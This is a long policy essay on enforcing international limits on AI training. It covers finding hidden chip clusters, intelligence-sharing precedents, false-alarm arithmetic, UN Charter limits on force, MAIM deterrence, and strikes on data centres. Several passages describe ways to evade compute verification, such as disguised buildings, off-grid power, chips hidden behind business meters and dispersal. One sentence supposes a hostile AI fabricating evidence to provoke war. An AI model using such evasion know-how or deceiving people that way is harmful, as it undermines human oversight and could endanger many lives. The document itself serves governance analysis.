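Sales records are better for identifying who owns chips than for finding the buildings that hold them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) explains that the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, while its separate survey of large data centres located only 15 per cent of the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten think about a million chips would remain unaccounted for after further tracing, 250 times as many as A is looking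 for.

Satellites are good at finding data centres above about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100 chips, because these need cooling equipment that looks out of place on a small building. A site with 1,000 chips has cooling equipment like that of a hotel or supermarket, and one with 100 chips fits in a shipping container. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an image classifier that recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its test but missed all four below that size. Owners can also disguise larger sites. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds that a data centre on the seabed is feasible, but that an ordinary-looking industrial building is easier to set up in secret.

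Electricity data could reveal smaller sites. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, calculates that 16 H100s and their cooling continuously draw about 26 kilowatts, about as much as 20 American households. Utilities have found loads of this size before. In British Columbia, BC Hydro compared the power entering each part of its network with the power recorded on customers' meters, and used the gaps to find cannabis farms that were stealing electricity. The utility cut the theft by more than 80 per cent.

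However, Parshall assumes that the office can trust the measurements. If B's government owns the project, it may also control the utility. The government could also power the project without using the grid. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that 100,000 H100s need about 130 megawatts of power, which the nuclear reactors on some aircraft carriers could supply.

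Searching everyone's electricity records also intrudes on people who have done nothing wrong. Sacramento's utility gave police lists of customers who used more than 3.8 kilowatts on average, to help them find cannabis growers. A California court ended the practice in 2025 after a lawsuit by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group.

### An observatory without secrets

Some of this information could be public. *The Case for a Global AI Observatory (GAIO), 2023* (Mulgan, Malone and colleagues, 2023) proposes a body modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, though it would have to work much faster. The observatory would keep a database of AI incidents and a register of the most influential systems, and gather figures on spending and use. Expert groups would study AI's effects on areas such as jobs and health care. The observatory would also draft model laws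 and publish an annual report with forecasts for the next two or three years. Governments would decide how to act on its findings.

Anyone could check the observatory's work and point out mistakes, which is rarely possible with secret intelligence. A good public register of data centres would also help an enforcer by reducing the number of buildings it had to investigate. But the observatory would learn about the warehouse only if somebody reported it. Mulgan and colleagues suggest whistleblower schemes like those of the US government, which pay employees to report wrongdoing. An informant inside the project may be the best hope of finding it without spies.

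### Collecting secrets or borrowing them

An office that needed secret information could run its own intelligence service or rely on those of its members. International law offers little guidance on either. Chesterman (2006) observes in *The Spy Who Came in from the Cold War* that most states condemn spying and also practise it, and that very few treaties deal with it directly. Some arms control agreements do protect it. Andersson Sundén and colleagues found ten clauses that forbid a state to interfere with another's monitoring by satellite and similar means, and seven that forbid concealment. All seventeen were in treaties between two states, so a worldwide AI treaty with such clauses would be new.

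With its own intelligence service, the office could choose its targets and would know how reliable each source was. It would not depend on what governments chose to share or when they shared it. But a capable service is expensive. In 2024 the US Congress gave the country's national intelligence programme $76.5 billion, more than 150 times the IAEA's annual budget. Member states would also be paying an international agency to spy on them, and any government that caught one of its agents could treat the whole office as hostile.

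Borrowing intelligence from member governments is cheaper and gives the office access to existing satellites and informants. But it also makes the office dependent on a few powerful members, who may pass on only what suits them or use the office as cover for their own spying. As a compromise, the office could buy commercial satellite images, collect what it can openly, and employ enough analysts to test what governments tell it. Chesterman notes that most Western services already separate collection from analysis, so that the people who gather a secret do not have the final say on what it means.

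### UNSCOM and the governments that helped it

The United Nations Special Commission, UNSCOM, came closer than any other international inspectorate to having an intelligence service. The Security Council created it in April 1991 to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. Iraq had just lost the Gulf War and had to accept terms that few states would agree to voluntarily. Inspectors could go anywhere without notice, question people, copy documents and photograph sites from the air.

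The UN had neither the experts nor the satellites for this work. The *Summary of the compendium of Iraq's proscribed weapons programmes* (2006), by UNMOVIC, the body that replaced UNSCOM, describes how the UN asked governments for specialists, imagery and information, and usually got them free. This help proved valuable in June 1991, when American intelligence led inspectors to a convoy of uranium-enrichment equipment that Iraq was trying to hide.

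By 1996 UNSCOM's inspectors in Iraq were also using radio scanners, which TIME reported came from Israeli intelligence, to listen to the units that were hiding weapons. *U.S. Says It Collected Iraq Intelligence Via UNSCOM* (Lippman and Gellman, 1999) reports that the recordings were carried by hand to Britain, Israel and the United States for analysis. UNSCOM's leaders knew about this, and it served their mandate. But the same units protected President Saddam Hussein, so governments that wanted him gone could learn about his security as well as his weapons.

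UNSCOM's leaders reportedly did not know about another operation. UNSCOM had cameras at more than 300 Iraqi sites, and in March 1996 it began sending the pictures to Baghdad through radio relay stations. Gellman (1999), in *U.S. Spied on Iraq Via U.N*, reported that the American technicians who built the stations were intelligence operatives and had hidden antennas inside them to intercept the Iraqi army's communications, most of which had nothing to do with forbidden weapons. One US official said that Washington had not wanted to depend on a multinational body that might stop operating.

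The evidence for the hidden antennas is weaker than for the scanners, which the US government acknowledged. Gellman relied on anonymous officials and classified documents. Rolf Ekeus, UNSCOM's chairman until 1997, did not believe the story, because Iraqi technicians kept dismantling the relay stations and should have noticed anything odd. A White House spokesman told reporters that all the American work had supported UNSCOM, but would not discuss whether its leaders had been kept in the dark, according to CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?*

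The spying did not by itself end UNSCOM. Iraq had obstructed the inspectors from the start, and they left in December 1998, just before American and British bombing and before either newspaper story appeared. But the stories supported Iraq's long-standing accusation of spying and made it harder for the same inspectors to return. UN inspectors did not go back to Iraq for almost four years.

In 1999 a UN panel recommended that inspectors be UN employees wherever possible, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*. The new body, UNMOVIC, hired most of its own staff and bought its own equipment. Only its chairman and one intelligence officer received secrets from governments, and it passed no information back, according to the Washington Institute, an American think tank. Independence had a drawback, since governments had lent UNSCOM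 some of their best people. UNMOVIC's *Observations and Lessons Learned* nevertheless calls complete independence a prerequisite for a UN inspectorate.

By contrast, the AI agreement that Scher and colleagues drafted relies on national intelligence agencies to help locate chips, and gives special support to American and Chinese efforts to verify compliance independently. Other members would have good reason to fear that the two countries would use what they learned for purposes unrelated to AI safety.

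### Tips about North Korea and Iran

The IAEA has had more success with intelligence from governments, mainly because it could compare it with its own measurements. In 1992 North Korea said that it had separated a small amount of plutonium once, in 1990. Inspectors' samples indicated that it had done so several times. In February 1993 the IAEA showed its Board American satellite photographs of two sites that appeared to hold undeclared nuclear waste. The Board backed a special inspection, but North Korea refused it.

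North Korea complained that the IAEA was acting on intelligence from an enemy. That was true, but the samples gave inspectors their own reason to ask for access. They never got it, so they could not establish how much plutonium North Korea had made.

The Iranian case took much longer. In 2005 American officials showed the IAEA documents, reportedly from a laptop smuggled out of Iran, that described work connected with a nuclear warhead. Iran called them forgeries. Some governments would not let the IAEA give Iran copies, so Iran had to answer accusations without being able to examine all the evidence. By November 2011 the IAEA had more than a thousand pages of documents and information from more than ten member states. It judged this material, together with its own findings, credible overall. In December 2015 it concluded that before the end of 2003 Iran had carried out a coordinated effort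 relevant to building a bomb, and it found no credible sign of such work after 2009.

Inspectors could check one later tip much faster. In September 2018, Israeli Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu accused Iran of storing nuclear equipment and material in a warehouse in the Turquzabad district of Tehran. Inspectors took samples there in early 2019, after containers had left the site, and still found particles of processed uranium.

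### The wrong assessment of Iraq

In October 2002 the US intelligence agencies stated with high confidence that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. Most also believed it was rebuilding its nuclear programme. Their claim that Iraq had mobile laboratories for making biological weapons rested largely on one defector, code-named Curveball. German intelligence handled him and did not let American officers question him before the war. He said the laboratories left one building by a route that satellite images showed was blocked by a wall, but analysts suspected Iraq had put the wall there to deceive them. He later admitted he had made the story up.

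UNMOVIC carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites in less than four months, starting in November 2002. It was under great pressure to follow up governments' leads. Hans Blix, who led it, told the BBC in June 2003 that inspectors had found something at only three of the sites that intelligence agencies suggested, and had found no weapons of mass destruction at any of them.

The CIA believed that Iraq had tried to buy aluminium tubes for enriching uranium, but IAEA inspectors concluded that the tubes were probably for ordinary rockets. The IAEA also found that documents about an Iraqi attempt to buy uranium from Niger were forgeries. Mohamed ElBaradei, who headed the agency, recalls in *The Age of Deception* that this made little impact. On 17 March 2003 American officials advised him to withdraw his inspectors, and the invasion began three days later.

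The American-led inspectors who then searched Iraq found no stockpiles and concluded that it had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991. In 2005 a US presidential commission said the intelligence agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their pre-war judgements about Iraq's weapons of mass destruction.

The inspectors reported that they had found no evidence of such weapons, but also that Iraq could not account for many it had once possessed. Blix suspected that some remained. UNMOVIC later wrote that a country under inspection often cannot prove a negative, and Iraq had made this harder by destroying weapons and records in secret. The inspectors did find missiles that exceeded the permitted range, and were supervising their destruction when they had to leave.

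In Iraq, inspections gave a more accurate picture than secret intelligence, although they needed more time to settle the remaining doubts. B could face the same problem as Iraq, because even if inspectors found the warehouse empty, A could still claim that the chips had been moved.

### Why most alarms could be false

Honest and careful analysts who are looking for something rare can still be wrong about most of the sites they flag. Suppose an office monitors 1,000 sites, of which 2 are breaking the rules, and its system raises an alarm at 95 per cent of guilty sites and 5 per cent of innocent ones. On average, it would flag about 50 innocent sites and 2 guilty ones.

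- Correct alarms: 2 × 0.95 = 1.9
- False alarms: 998 × 0.05 = 49.9
- Total alarms: 51.8

Only about 2 of the roughly 52 alarms are correct, so any one alarm has less than a 4 per cent chance of being right. An office that attacked every suspect site would hit about 26 innocent sites for each guilty one. Even then, it would have about a 10 per cent chance of missing at least one of the two violators.

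Catching every violator would barely improve these odds, because nearly all the errors come from the 998 innocent sites. Cutting the false alarm rate from 5 per cent to 0.5 per cent would help far more, making about 28 per cent of alarms correct. A second test that was just as accurate and completely independent would raise the figure from under 4 per cent to 42 per cent. But tests are seldom completely independent. A cryptocurrency mine uses a lot of power day and night and gives off a lot of heat, so it could fool both an electricity monitor and an infrared camera. Similarly, the nearly 100 intelligence reports from Curveball all depended on one man's honesty.

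A visit is a different kind of test, since inspectors can count the chips and examine how they have been used. Visiting all 52 suspect sites is manageable. A mistaken visit would take up some of an innocent business's time and intrude on its privacy, while a mistaken air strike could kill people and start a war. The office should therefore confirm a suspicion on site before anyone uses force, unless it has far better evidence than an alarm of this kind.

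False-alarm rates are hard to know in advance. Parshall suggests inspecting buildings whose power use stays almost constant, as it would at a site that trains AI around the clock. In one collection of measured buildings that averaged more than 50 kilowatts, 6 out of 796 fitted this description. In a model meant to represent commercial buildings across the United States, only about 8 out of 492,000 did. The office would have to visit about 3,700 buildings that don't train AI if the measured buildings are typical of American ones, but only about 8 if the model is right.

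An evader could also hide chips behind the electricity meter of a larger business. Parshall estimates that about 235,000 American sites could each conceal a group of 16 chips. A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would need about 130 such groups for two years. Fewer than 3,000 random inspections a year would give a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one group in that time, far fewer than the 30,000 or so that the US workplace safety regulator makes each year. But the inspectors would expect to find only about three of the groups in some 5,300 visits over the two years. A run just above the limit of 10²⁴ FLOP might need only two groups. By the same method, a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of them would require about 90,000 visits a year.

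A has more evidence than a single alarm. The missing chips, the electricity and the engineer together make the warehouse much more suspicious than a building chosen at random, but none of them shows that the chips are training a model. Detailed power readings might show this. Parshall cites research that distinguishes training from ordinary use by the rhythm of a facility's power draw. But A would need B's utility to supply the readings or a spy to obtain them.

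The evidence is strong enough for A to ask for an inspection but too weak to justify an attack. If B refused, A would have more reason for suspicion but still no proof, because governments also refuse inspections to protect military secrets or to avoid looking weak. Iraq obstructed inspectors for years after it had destroyed its chemical weapons.

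## Military powers and who may use them

If B turned inspectors away and A still believed the warehouse held a forbidden training run, A could pressure B's government or attack the project.

| Measure | What it could do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Economic sanctions | Make defiance expensive for B | They take months or years to hurt |
| Blockade of chips | Stop the next shipment | The 4,000 chips have already arrived |
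| Cyber sabotage | Corrupt the training run or wreck the cooling | The developer can repair the damage and restart |
| Strike on the data centre | Destroy the chips and the building | It could start a war, and copies of the model may survive |
| Standing international force | Seize or destroy the site on an international body's orders | No such force exists |

Scher and colleagues would start with export controls, sanctions and visa bans. States may generally choose whom they trade with, so they don't need permission for most of these measures. A blockade, by contrast, uses ships or aircraft to stop other countries' goods, and the UN General Assembly's 1974 definition of aggression includes blockading a state's ports.

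States can also intercept single shipments. In October 2003, German and Italian authorities diverted the *BBC China*, a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. Libya, which was already negotiating with Britain and the United States, gave up its nuclear weapons programme two months later. AI chips are harder to intercept. The 4,000 chips in the warehouse would weigh about 65 tonnes when mounted in servers, and one large cargo aircraft could carry them.

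### What the UN Charter allows

The UN Charter of 1945 forbids states from using or threatening force against one another. The main exceptions are self-defence and force that the Security Council authorises.

The UN Security Council can order sanctions, or authorise a blockade or an attack, once it finds a threat to international peace. It has wide discretion over what counts as a threat, and in 2004 it described the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons as one. It could say the same of forbidden AI training. But a decision needs nine of the 15 votes and no veto from the United States, Russia, China, Britain or France. Each of these countries could therefore protect its own data centres and those of its friends. The American Baruch Plan of 1946 tried to avoid this problem for atomic energy by ruling out vetoes over punishment. If a veto blocks the council, the General Assembly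 can recommend action but cannot order it.

A state can defend itself without a Security Council vote. The Charter preserves this right "if an armed attack occurs", and many governments also accept force against an attack that is about to happen. The usual test comes from a dispute over the *Caroline*, an American steamer that British forces destroyed in 1837. It requires the need for self-defence to be immediate and overwhelming, with no time to deliberate. A training run is not an armed attack, and A would be acting on fear of what B, or the model, might do later. Most states reject such preventive force. A would have a much stronger case if AI agents running in the warehouse were already wrecking A's power grid.

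*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) argues that a bid for total dominance through superintelligence can be considered an act of war, and that norms will change as governments grasp the danger. Norms may change, but a state that attacked today could not rely on a change that has not yet happened.

A might also say that B had agreed to the attack in advance by signing a treaty that permits Protective Actions. A 1960 treaty gave Britain, Greece and Turkey a right to act if anyone overturned Cyprus's constitutional settlement. Turkey relied on that treaty when it invaded Cyprus in 1974 after a Greek-backed coup, and its troops are still there. Lawyers dispute whether the treaty allowed military force, since the UN Charter overrides conflicting treaties. A could not use the consent argument against a country that never signed the AI treaty.

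### Plans for an international air force

An international body with its own armed forces would not have to wait for a government to volunteer. Drawing on the work of the historian Waqar Zaidi, Chesterman (2025) describes in *Silicon Sovereigns* how British and American internationalists between the world wars hoped to create such a body to control the bomber, the most frightening technology of their day. They wanted to take aviation out of national hands. Civil aircraft would bind countries together through trade, and an international air force would punish aggressors. In 1933 *The Economist* called the case for internationalising aviation "overwhelming", though it was wary of French ambitions. Many of the supposedly global forces would have been one country's air force, usually the proposer's own, under an international flag.

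Enthusiasm for an international force peaked during the Second World War. In 1944 the American Society of International Law discussed in detail an air force that an international council could send at once against an aggressor. Support had faded by later that year, when the Allies met at Dumbarton Oaks in Washington to plan the United Nations. The Soviet delegation raised the idea of an international force, but the conference settled on national contingents that governments would lend to the Security Council.

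Article 43 of the UN Charter required states to negotiate "as soon as possible" the terms on which they would lend forces to the Security Council, but no state has ever concluded such an agreement. The Military Staff Committee, which was meant to advise the council on commanding the forces, reported in 1948 that it could not complete its task, though it still meets. The council instead authorises willing states to fight, as it did after Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990.

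A force for AI would face the same difficulty, because the countries best able to supply aircraft and cyber units also have the largest AI projects. They might lend these units for a raid on a small country's warehouse, but would probably withdraw them if the target were one of their own.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is meant to work without an international force or a Security Council vote. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect that no great power would let a rival approach superintelligence unopposed, because the rival could use the system to dominate everyone else or could lose control of it and endanger everyone. Other states would therefore threaten to sabotage the project, and would carry out the threat if necessary.

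The paper describes a ladder of escalation:

1. States spy on a rival's AI projects.
2. They sabotage them covertly, for example by degrading a training run.
3. They openly attack data centres or power plants by computer, or delete code.
4. They attack data centres or power plants physically.
5. They attack many data centres at once and threaten targets unrelated to AI.

Escalating in steps gives the rival a chance to back down. *Superintelligence Strategy* also recommends measures to keep the contest from turning into a general war. States would explain in advance how they might escalate, develop better cyberattacks to reduce their need for missiles, and build large data centres far from cities. They would also keep AI chips away from extremists and rogue regimes, which the threat might not deter. Eventually, states could supplement spying with inspections, and sabotage with jointly controlled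 off-switches.

The name MAIM recalls mutual assured destruction, in which either superpower could answer a nuclear attack with a devastating one during the Cold War. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, thinks MAIM reverses that logic, because nuclear peace depended on neither side being able to gain from striking first, whereas MAIM depends on both sides being ready to do so. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that MAIM is pre-emptive and compare it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. They hope MAIM will hold for some years, until states can move to a system they can verify.

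MAIM also has a legal problem that nuclear deterrence largely avoids. A state may threaten to defend itself against attack, but a threat to bomb a data centre because of what it might produce is much harder to reconcile with the UN Charter, even if the bombing never happens.

### Whether rivals could see the danger and agree on a line

A state that threatens to stop a rival from building superintelligence has to know when the rival is close. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold doubts that it would know. Chips and data centres are visible, but a better algorithm is harder to see and might matter more. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 surprised senior American officials in January 2025, although the United States had been watching China's AI industry for years. American analysts could also see a rival stockpiling chips for a national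 cloud service and wrongly conclude that it was rushing to build superintelligence.

A government that fears permanent subjugation if it misses a rival's breakthrough will attack on thin evidence, and the more readily it attacks, the more harmless projects it will hit. Its rival can foresee this and may attack first. Spying is only a partial solution, because an agent who can see how close a laboratory is to a breakthrough can probably also steal the breakthrough.

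Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. That is true, and states would probably spy on and sabotage each other anyway. But a public doctrine of pre-emption might make sabotage more likely as well as more orderly, and Hendrycks and Khoja do not show which effect would be larger.

States would also need a red line, the point at which they would attack. Hendrycks has suggested "intelligence recursion", in which thousands of AIs do AI research without human help. *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), objects that this line is very late. Ordinary automated programming could turn into recursion with little warning, and a state could approach it in steps too small to justify an attack. Anthropic already hands a growing share of its AI development to AI systems, with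 no clear point at which a rival should have intervened.

The essay also finds circular reasoning in *Superintelligence Strategy*, which says the threat of attack would give states the leverage to demand inspections. A state can't credibly threaten to respond until it sees that its rival has crossed the line, and it may need the inspections to see that.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that recursion would probably take months or years to produce superintelligence, which leaves time to respond, and that deterrence can work without an exact line. American generals have hinted at a nuclear response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure, and no rival has tested that threshold. The comparison only partly supports their argument, because a power grid failure would be obvious and no country has a routine need to take down another's grid. AI companies improve their models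 constantly, and the dangerous improvement may look much like the others.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that MAIM works only if the important decision-makers already believe in it, and that someone may always be unaware of it. MIRI would draw the line much earlier, as a compute threshold does, at chip manufacturing or large concentrations of chips, which outsiders can monitor more easily. But an early line forbids much harmless work, so a government would find it harder to justify going to war over a violation.

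### Sabotage against dispersed computing

Even a state that saw the danger in time might only delay the training run. Developers save copies of a model as training proceeds, so after an attack they can return to the last good copy. MIRI cites an estimate that Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges and came to light in 2010, affected only about 11 per cent of the machines it could have reached. If a similar attack disabled 11 per cent of the 4,000 chips in the warehouse, the run would reach the legal limit about 17 hours late. The MIRI essay also reports that in tabletop exercises where players act as the American and Chinese governments, sabotage commonly slowed both countries' projects, but its author had not yet seen sabotage halt them.

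Dispersal makes a physical attack harder too. If a developer spread its chips over ten sites and each strike had a 90 per cent chance of success, the chance of destroying all ten would be 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent. With a hundred sites it would be less than 1 in 30,000. Mazarr says that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. A partial success would still slow the developer, since with one site left in ten it would need about ten times as long to do the same computing work.

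Hendrycks and Khoja emphasise that the largest projects are vulnerable. Frontier training needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in buildings too large and hot to put underground easily. Security at most laboratories is poor, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. They add that protecting a project against these threats would take time and money that its developer needs for the race.

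However, a threat has to make defiance worse than obedience. In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a commentary from the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) point out that a state loses about as much by stopping its own project as by having a rival destroy it. The state might as well continue and hope its project survives. To deter it, the attacker would have to threaten something besides the project, which is the highest level of escalation and the most likely to lead to general war.

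*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) also notes that security at AI projects must be strong enough to keep terrorists from stealing the models, but weak enough for rival governments to see and sabotage the work. Security is unlikely to stay in that range for long, particularly if AI improves both hacking and defence.

Some RAND researchers would abandon the threat of attack. Mazarr thinks superintelligence will arrive gradually and unevenly, so no single moment will give one country total control. He proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI, while each disperses, hides and hardens its own. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also calls for a more resilient AI industry and does not try to restrict the pace of progress. Making AI harder to destroy is a sensible way to reduce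 the temptation to strike first, but it would also make any limit on AI harder to enforce, because a data centre that can survive a rival's attack can also survive an attack by a control office.

### Yudkowsky's proposal to strike rogue data centres

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, made the best-known case for physical attacks in an article for *TIME* in March 2023. He called for a worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exception for governments or armies, because he believes that a sufficiently powerful AI built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. He wrote that if a country outside the agreement built a large cluster of AI chips, states should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike", and that they should accept some risk of nuclear war to prevent large training runs.

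Some readers accused Yudkowsky of calling for violence, or even for nuclear strikes on countries that refused to sign the treaty. He replied that he opposed the first use of nuclear weapons. The nuclear risk he had in mind was that the country under attack might retaliate. He also distinguished lawful from unlawful force, writing in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* that lawful force is "meant to be predictable, predicted, avoidable, and avoided". He argued that all law ultimately rests on force, and that an honest advocate of a treaty should admit the harm that enforcing it might cause.

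This answers the charge that Yudkowsky was encouraging private violence, but it does less to show that the strikes would be lawful, since countries outside an agreement have not consented to it. He concedes that most treaties bind only their members and that his proposal would be extraordinary.

Other critics doubted that the threat would work. If China threatened to bomb AI laboratories in the United States unless they closed, the American government would almost certainly refuse, suspecting a bluff and fearing that giving in would invite more demands. It might then hide its data centres and work faster. Critics also argued that a world frightened enough to risk nuclear war over AI would have many better options, such as sanctions or a vast programme of safety research. A hostile AI could also use false evidence of a secret data centre to start a war between its opponents.

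Yudkowsky replies to the first of these objections that states must say clearly beforehand what would make them fight, because he thinks vagueness about this helped cause both world wars. He argues that if several powers sincerely believed a large AI project could kill their populations, they would attack it whatever its owner threatened, and the owner would be safer knowing that. This is persuasive if the belief is sincere and the owner can tell. But governments also have reasons to fake such resolve, so a rival might reasonably ignore a true warning.

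### What the strikes on Osirak and Iran achieved

Yudkowsky cites Israel's attack on Iraq's Osirak reactor as a precedent. On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed the French-built reactor near Baghdad before it began operating. Israel claimed self-defence, but the Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the attack.

The raid destroyed one possible source of plutonium for a bomb, but Iraqi scientists kept their knowledge, and the attack seems to have strengthened their government's motivation. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer concluded in 2011 that Iraq had been drifting towards a nuclear option before the raid and began a determined secret weapons programme after it. The new programme relied on enriching uranium at sites that the IAEA did not know about, whereas Osirak had been open to its inspectors. Yudkowsky thinks that without the raid Iraq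 might well have had nuclear weapons when it invaded Kuwait in 1990. Nobody can rule that out, but ending the secret programme took a much larger war and years of intrusive inspections.

The attacks on Iran in June 2025 were far bigger. Reuters reports that the 12-day campaign destroyed or badly damaged all of Iran's enrichment plants except the newly declared one near Isfahan. Israel also killed more than a dozen nuclear scientists. Replacing the plants could take years. But Iran's programme has trained thousands of people, so the knowledge of how centrifuges work remains, and much of the enriched uranium appears to have survived.

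The effect on inspections is clearer. On 25 June 2025, the day after the ceasefire, Iran's parliament voted to suspend cooperation with the IAEA. The agency does not know whether the Isfahan plant contains nuclear material (The National, *IAEA expresses concern over Iranian underground uranium-enrichment plant*, 2026). Attacks hit Iranian nuclear facilities again in a war that began on 28 February 2026 (Hürriyet Daily News, *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*). In November the United States, Britain, France and Germany were still accusing Iran of "stonewalling" over access to the sites bombed in 2025 (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*, 2026).

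It is not known whether the bombing made Iran's leaders more eager to build a nuclear weapon. They might have concluded that only a bomb would protect them, or that trying to build one would lead to more bombing. Those who bombed Iran to stop it from building a weapon now have less information with which to find out.

An attack on AI could leave even more behind, because model weights are easy to copy. The weights of a model the size of gpt-oss-120B fit on a memory stick, and the company in the warehouse could have sent a copy abroad hours before the attack. A strike would be most useful if it came early in a training run, before there was much to copy, and if other countries then refused to replace the chips. But early in the run, A would also have the least evidence of what the run was for.

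### When the host has nuclear weapons

Now suppose B has nuclear weapons, its government owns the project, and B says it will treat any attack on the warehouse as an attack on the state.

Countries with nuclear weapons can still be attacked. In May 2025 India and Pakistan bombed each other for four days, and the next month Ukrainian drones destroyed Russian bombers designed to carry nuclear weapons. Nobody used a nuclear weapon in either case, but there have been too few such episodes to show that the risk is small, and attackers may not know what they are risking. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, President Kennedy's advisers considered bombing the Soviet missile sites without knowing that Soviet forces in Cuba also had dozens of short-range nuclear weapons. Kennedy chose a naval blockade instead, which gave both governments time to negotiate.

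A's decision would depend on probabilities like these, which are invented for illustration. Suppose A thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the warehouse holds a forbidden run, and that a strike would stop such a run 80 per cent of the time. The strike then has a 40 per cent chance of stopping a real violation. Suppose it also has a 5 per cent chance of starting a nuclear war.

| Chance that the finished model would cause extinction | Reduction in extinction risk if the strike ends the project for good | Reduction if only one strike in four does so |
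|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.4 points | 0.1 points |
| 10% | 4 points | 1 point |
| 90% | 36 points | 9 points |

Extinction would be worse than almost any nuclear war, so a person might accept a 5 per cent risk of nuclear war to remove a somewhat smaller risk of extinction. Even so, the strike looks reckless in the top row and justified in the bottom one. Much of the quarrel over Yudkowsky's article comes from disagreement about which row applies.

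The warehouse almost certainly belongs above the top row. A run that had just passed the limit would have used about a quarter of the compute behind DeepSeek-R1, which has not caused a catastrophe. Better algorithms could make the new model considerably more capable, but the limit is deliberately set far below the level at which its supporters expect catastrophe. A limit that low is a good trigger for inspections, but crossing it is a poor reason to risk a nuclear war, whatever the draft treaties presume about anyone who does so.

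A would have a harder choice if B continued the project for months, refused every inspection and moved it to a military base. Covert sabotage would then be A's most likely step, because B could ignore it without losing face. It would still be dangerous, because if A's hackers cut the power to a base that also housed nuclear forces, B's commanders might mistake the blackout for the start of a larger attack.

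Letting an international control office decide whether to strike could win the support of more governments, and might prevent a strike based on one country's bad intelligence. But B's missiles would still be just as dangerous to the countries that supplied the aircraft.

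## One agency or several, and what a national office could do

Before anyone could order a strike on the warehouse, someone would have to find the chips, judge what they were being used for and decide how to respond. The main argument for giving one office police, intelligence and military powers is that it could do all of this itself, and therefore faster. The suspected run would pass the legal limit in less than six days. If an intelligence service, a prosecutor and a defence ministry each spent two days in turn studying the evidence, the run would pass the limit before anyone acted.

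A single office might also keep secrets better, because fewer people would handle the file. Secrecy matters when a suspect who hears of the inquiry could move the chips overnight. A single office might also close the gap between the people who have information and the people who can act on it. The American failure to find two hijackers before the attacks of 11 September 2001 is the best evidence that such gaps are dangerous.

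### The wall between intelligence and criminal investigators

In January 2000 the CIA, the American foreign intelligence service, watched Khalid al-Mihdhar meet other suspected terrorists in Malaysia. The CIA knew that he had an American visa. Two months later it learned that another man from the group, Nawaf al-Hazmi, had flown to Los Angeles. It did not put either man on a watchlist until August 2001.

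The 9/11 Commission, which investigated the attacks for the US government, describes a meeting in New York on 11 June 2001 with FBI agents investigating the bombing of an American warship, the USS *Cole*. The FBI does both police and intelligence work inside the United States. One of its analysts showed the agents photographs from Malaysia but did not tell them about reports linking Mihdhar to a suspected terrorist facility, because the reports were marked not to be shared with criminal investigators without permission. A CIA analyst in the room knew about Mihdhar's visa, but nobody asked him and he did not mention it. Mihdhar received a new visa two days later and flew to New York on 4 July.

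The FBI began looking for Mihdhar in late August. One of the *Cole* agents wanted to help, but the analyst told him that criminal investigators could not take part. The agent replied in an angry email that "someday someone will die". The FBI gave the search to an agent who had never handled a counterterrorism lead and had 30 days to respond. On 11 September, Mihdhar and Hazmi helped hijack the aircraft that hit the Pentagon.

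Officials called the barrier between intelligence and criminal investigators "the wall". It grew out of a 1978 law that lets a special court approve surveillance of people who work for a foreign power. Judges insisted that the "primary purpose" of such surveillance be intelligence, so that detectives could not use it to avoid the ordinary rules for criminal warrants. In 1995 the Justice Department issued procedures for passing the results to prosecutors. The 9/11 Commission found that officials misunderstood these procedures almost immediately. The FBI's deputy director warned agents that sharing too much could end their careers, and many came to believe they could not share any intelligence with criminal investigators.

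John Ashcroft, the attorney general during the attacks, called the wall "the single greatest structural cause for Sept. 11", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fingers Point at an Intelligence ‘Wall’*. But Grewe (2004), in *Legal Barriers to Information Sharing*, a study for the commission's staff, found that no law had stopped the *Cole* agent from joining the search. The 1995 procedures covered how the FBI passed its own intelligence to prosecutors, but the information about Mihdhar came from other agencies, and the person who wanted it was an FBI agent. By late August the analyst had permission to share the reports with criminal agents, but she did not tell him.

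This is weak evidence for merging agencies, because the FBI already had both police and intelligence powers, and the wall separated its own criminal investigators from its intelligence investigators. A merger with the CIA might have helped, but the FBI also lacked clear rules and a person in charge of the case.

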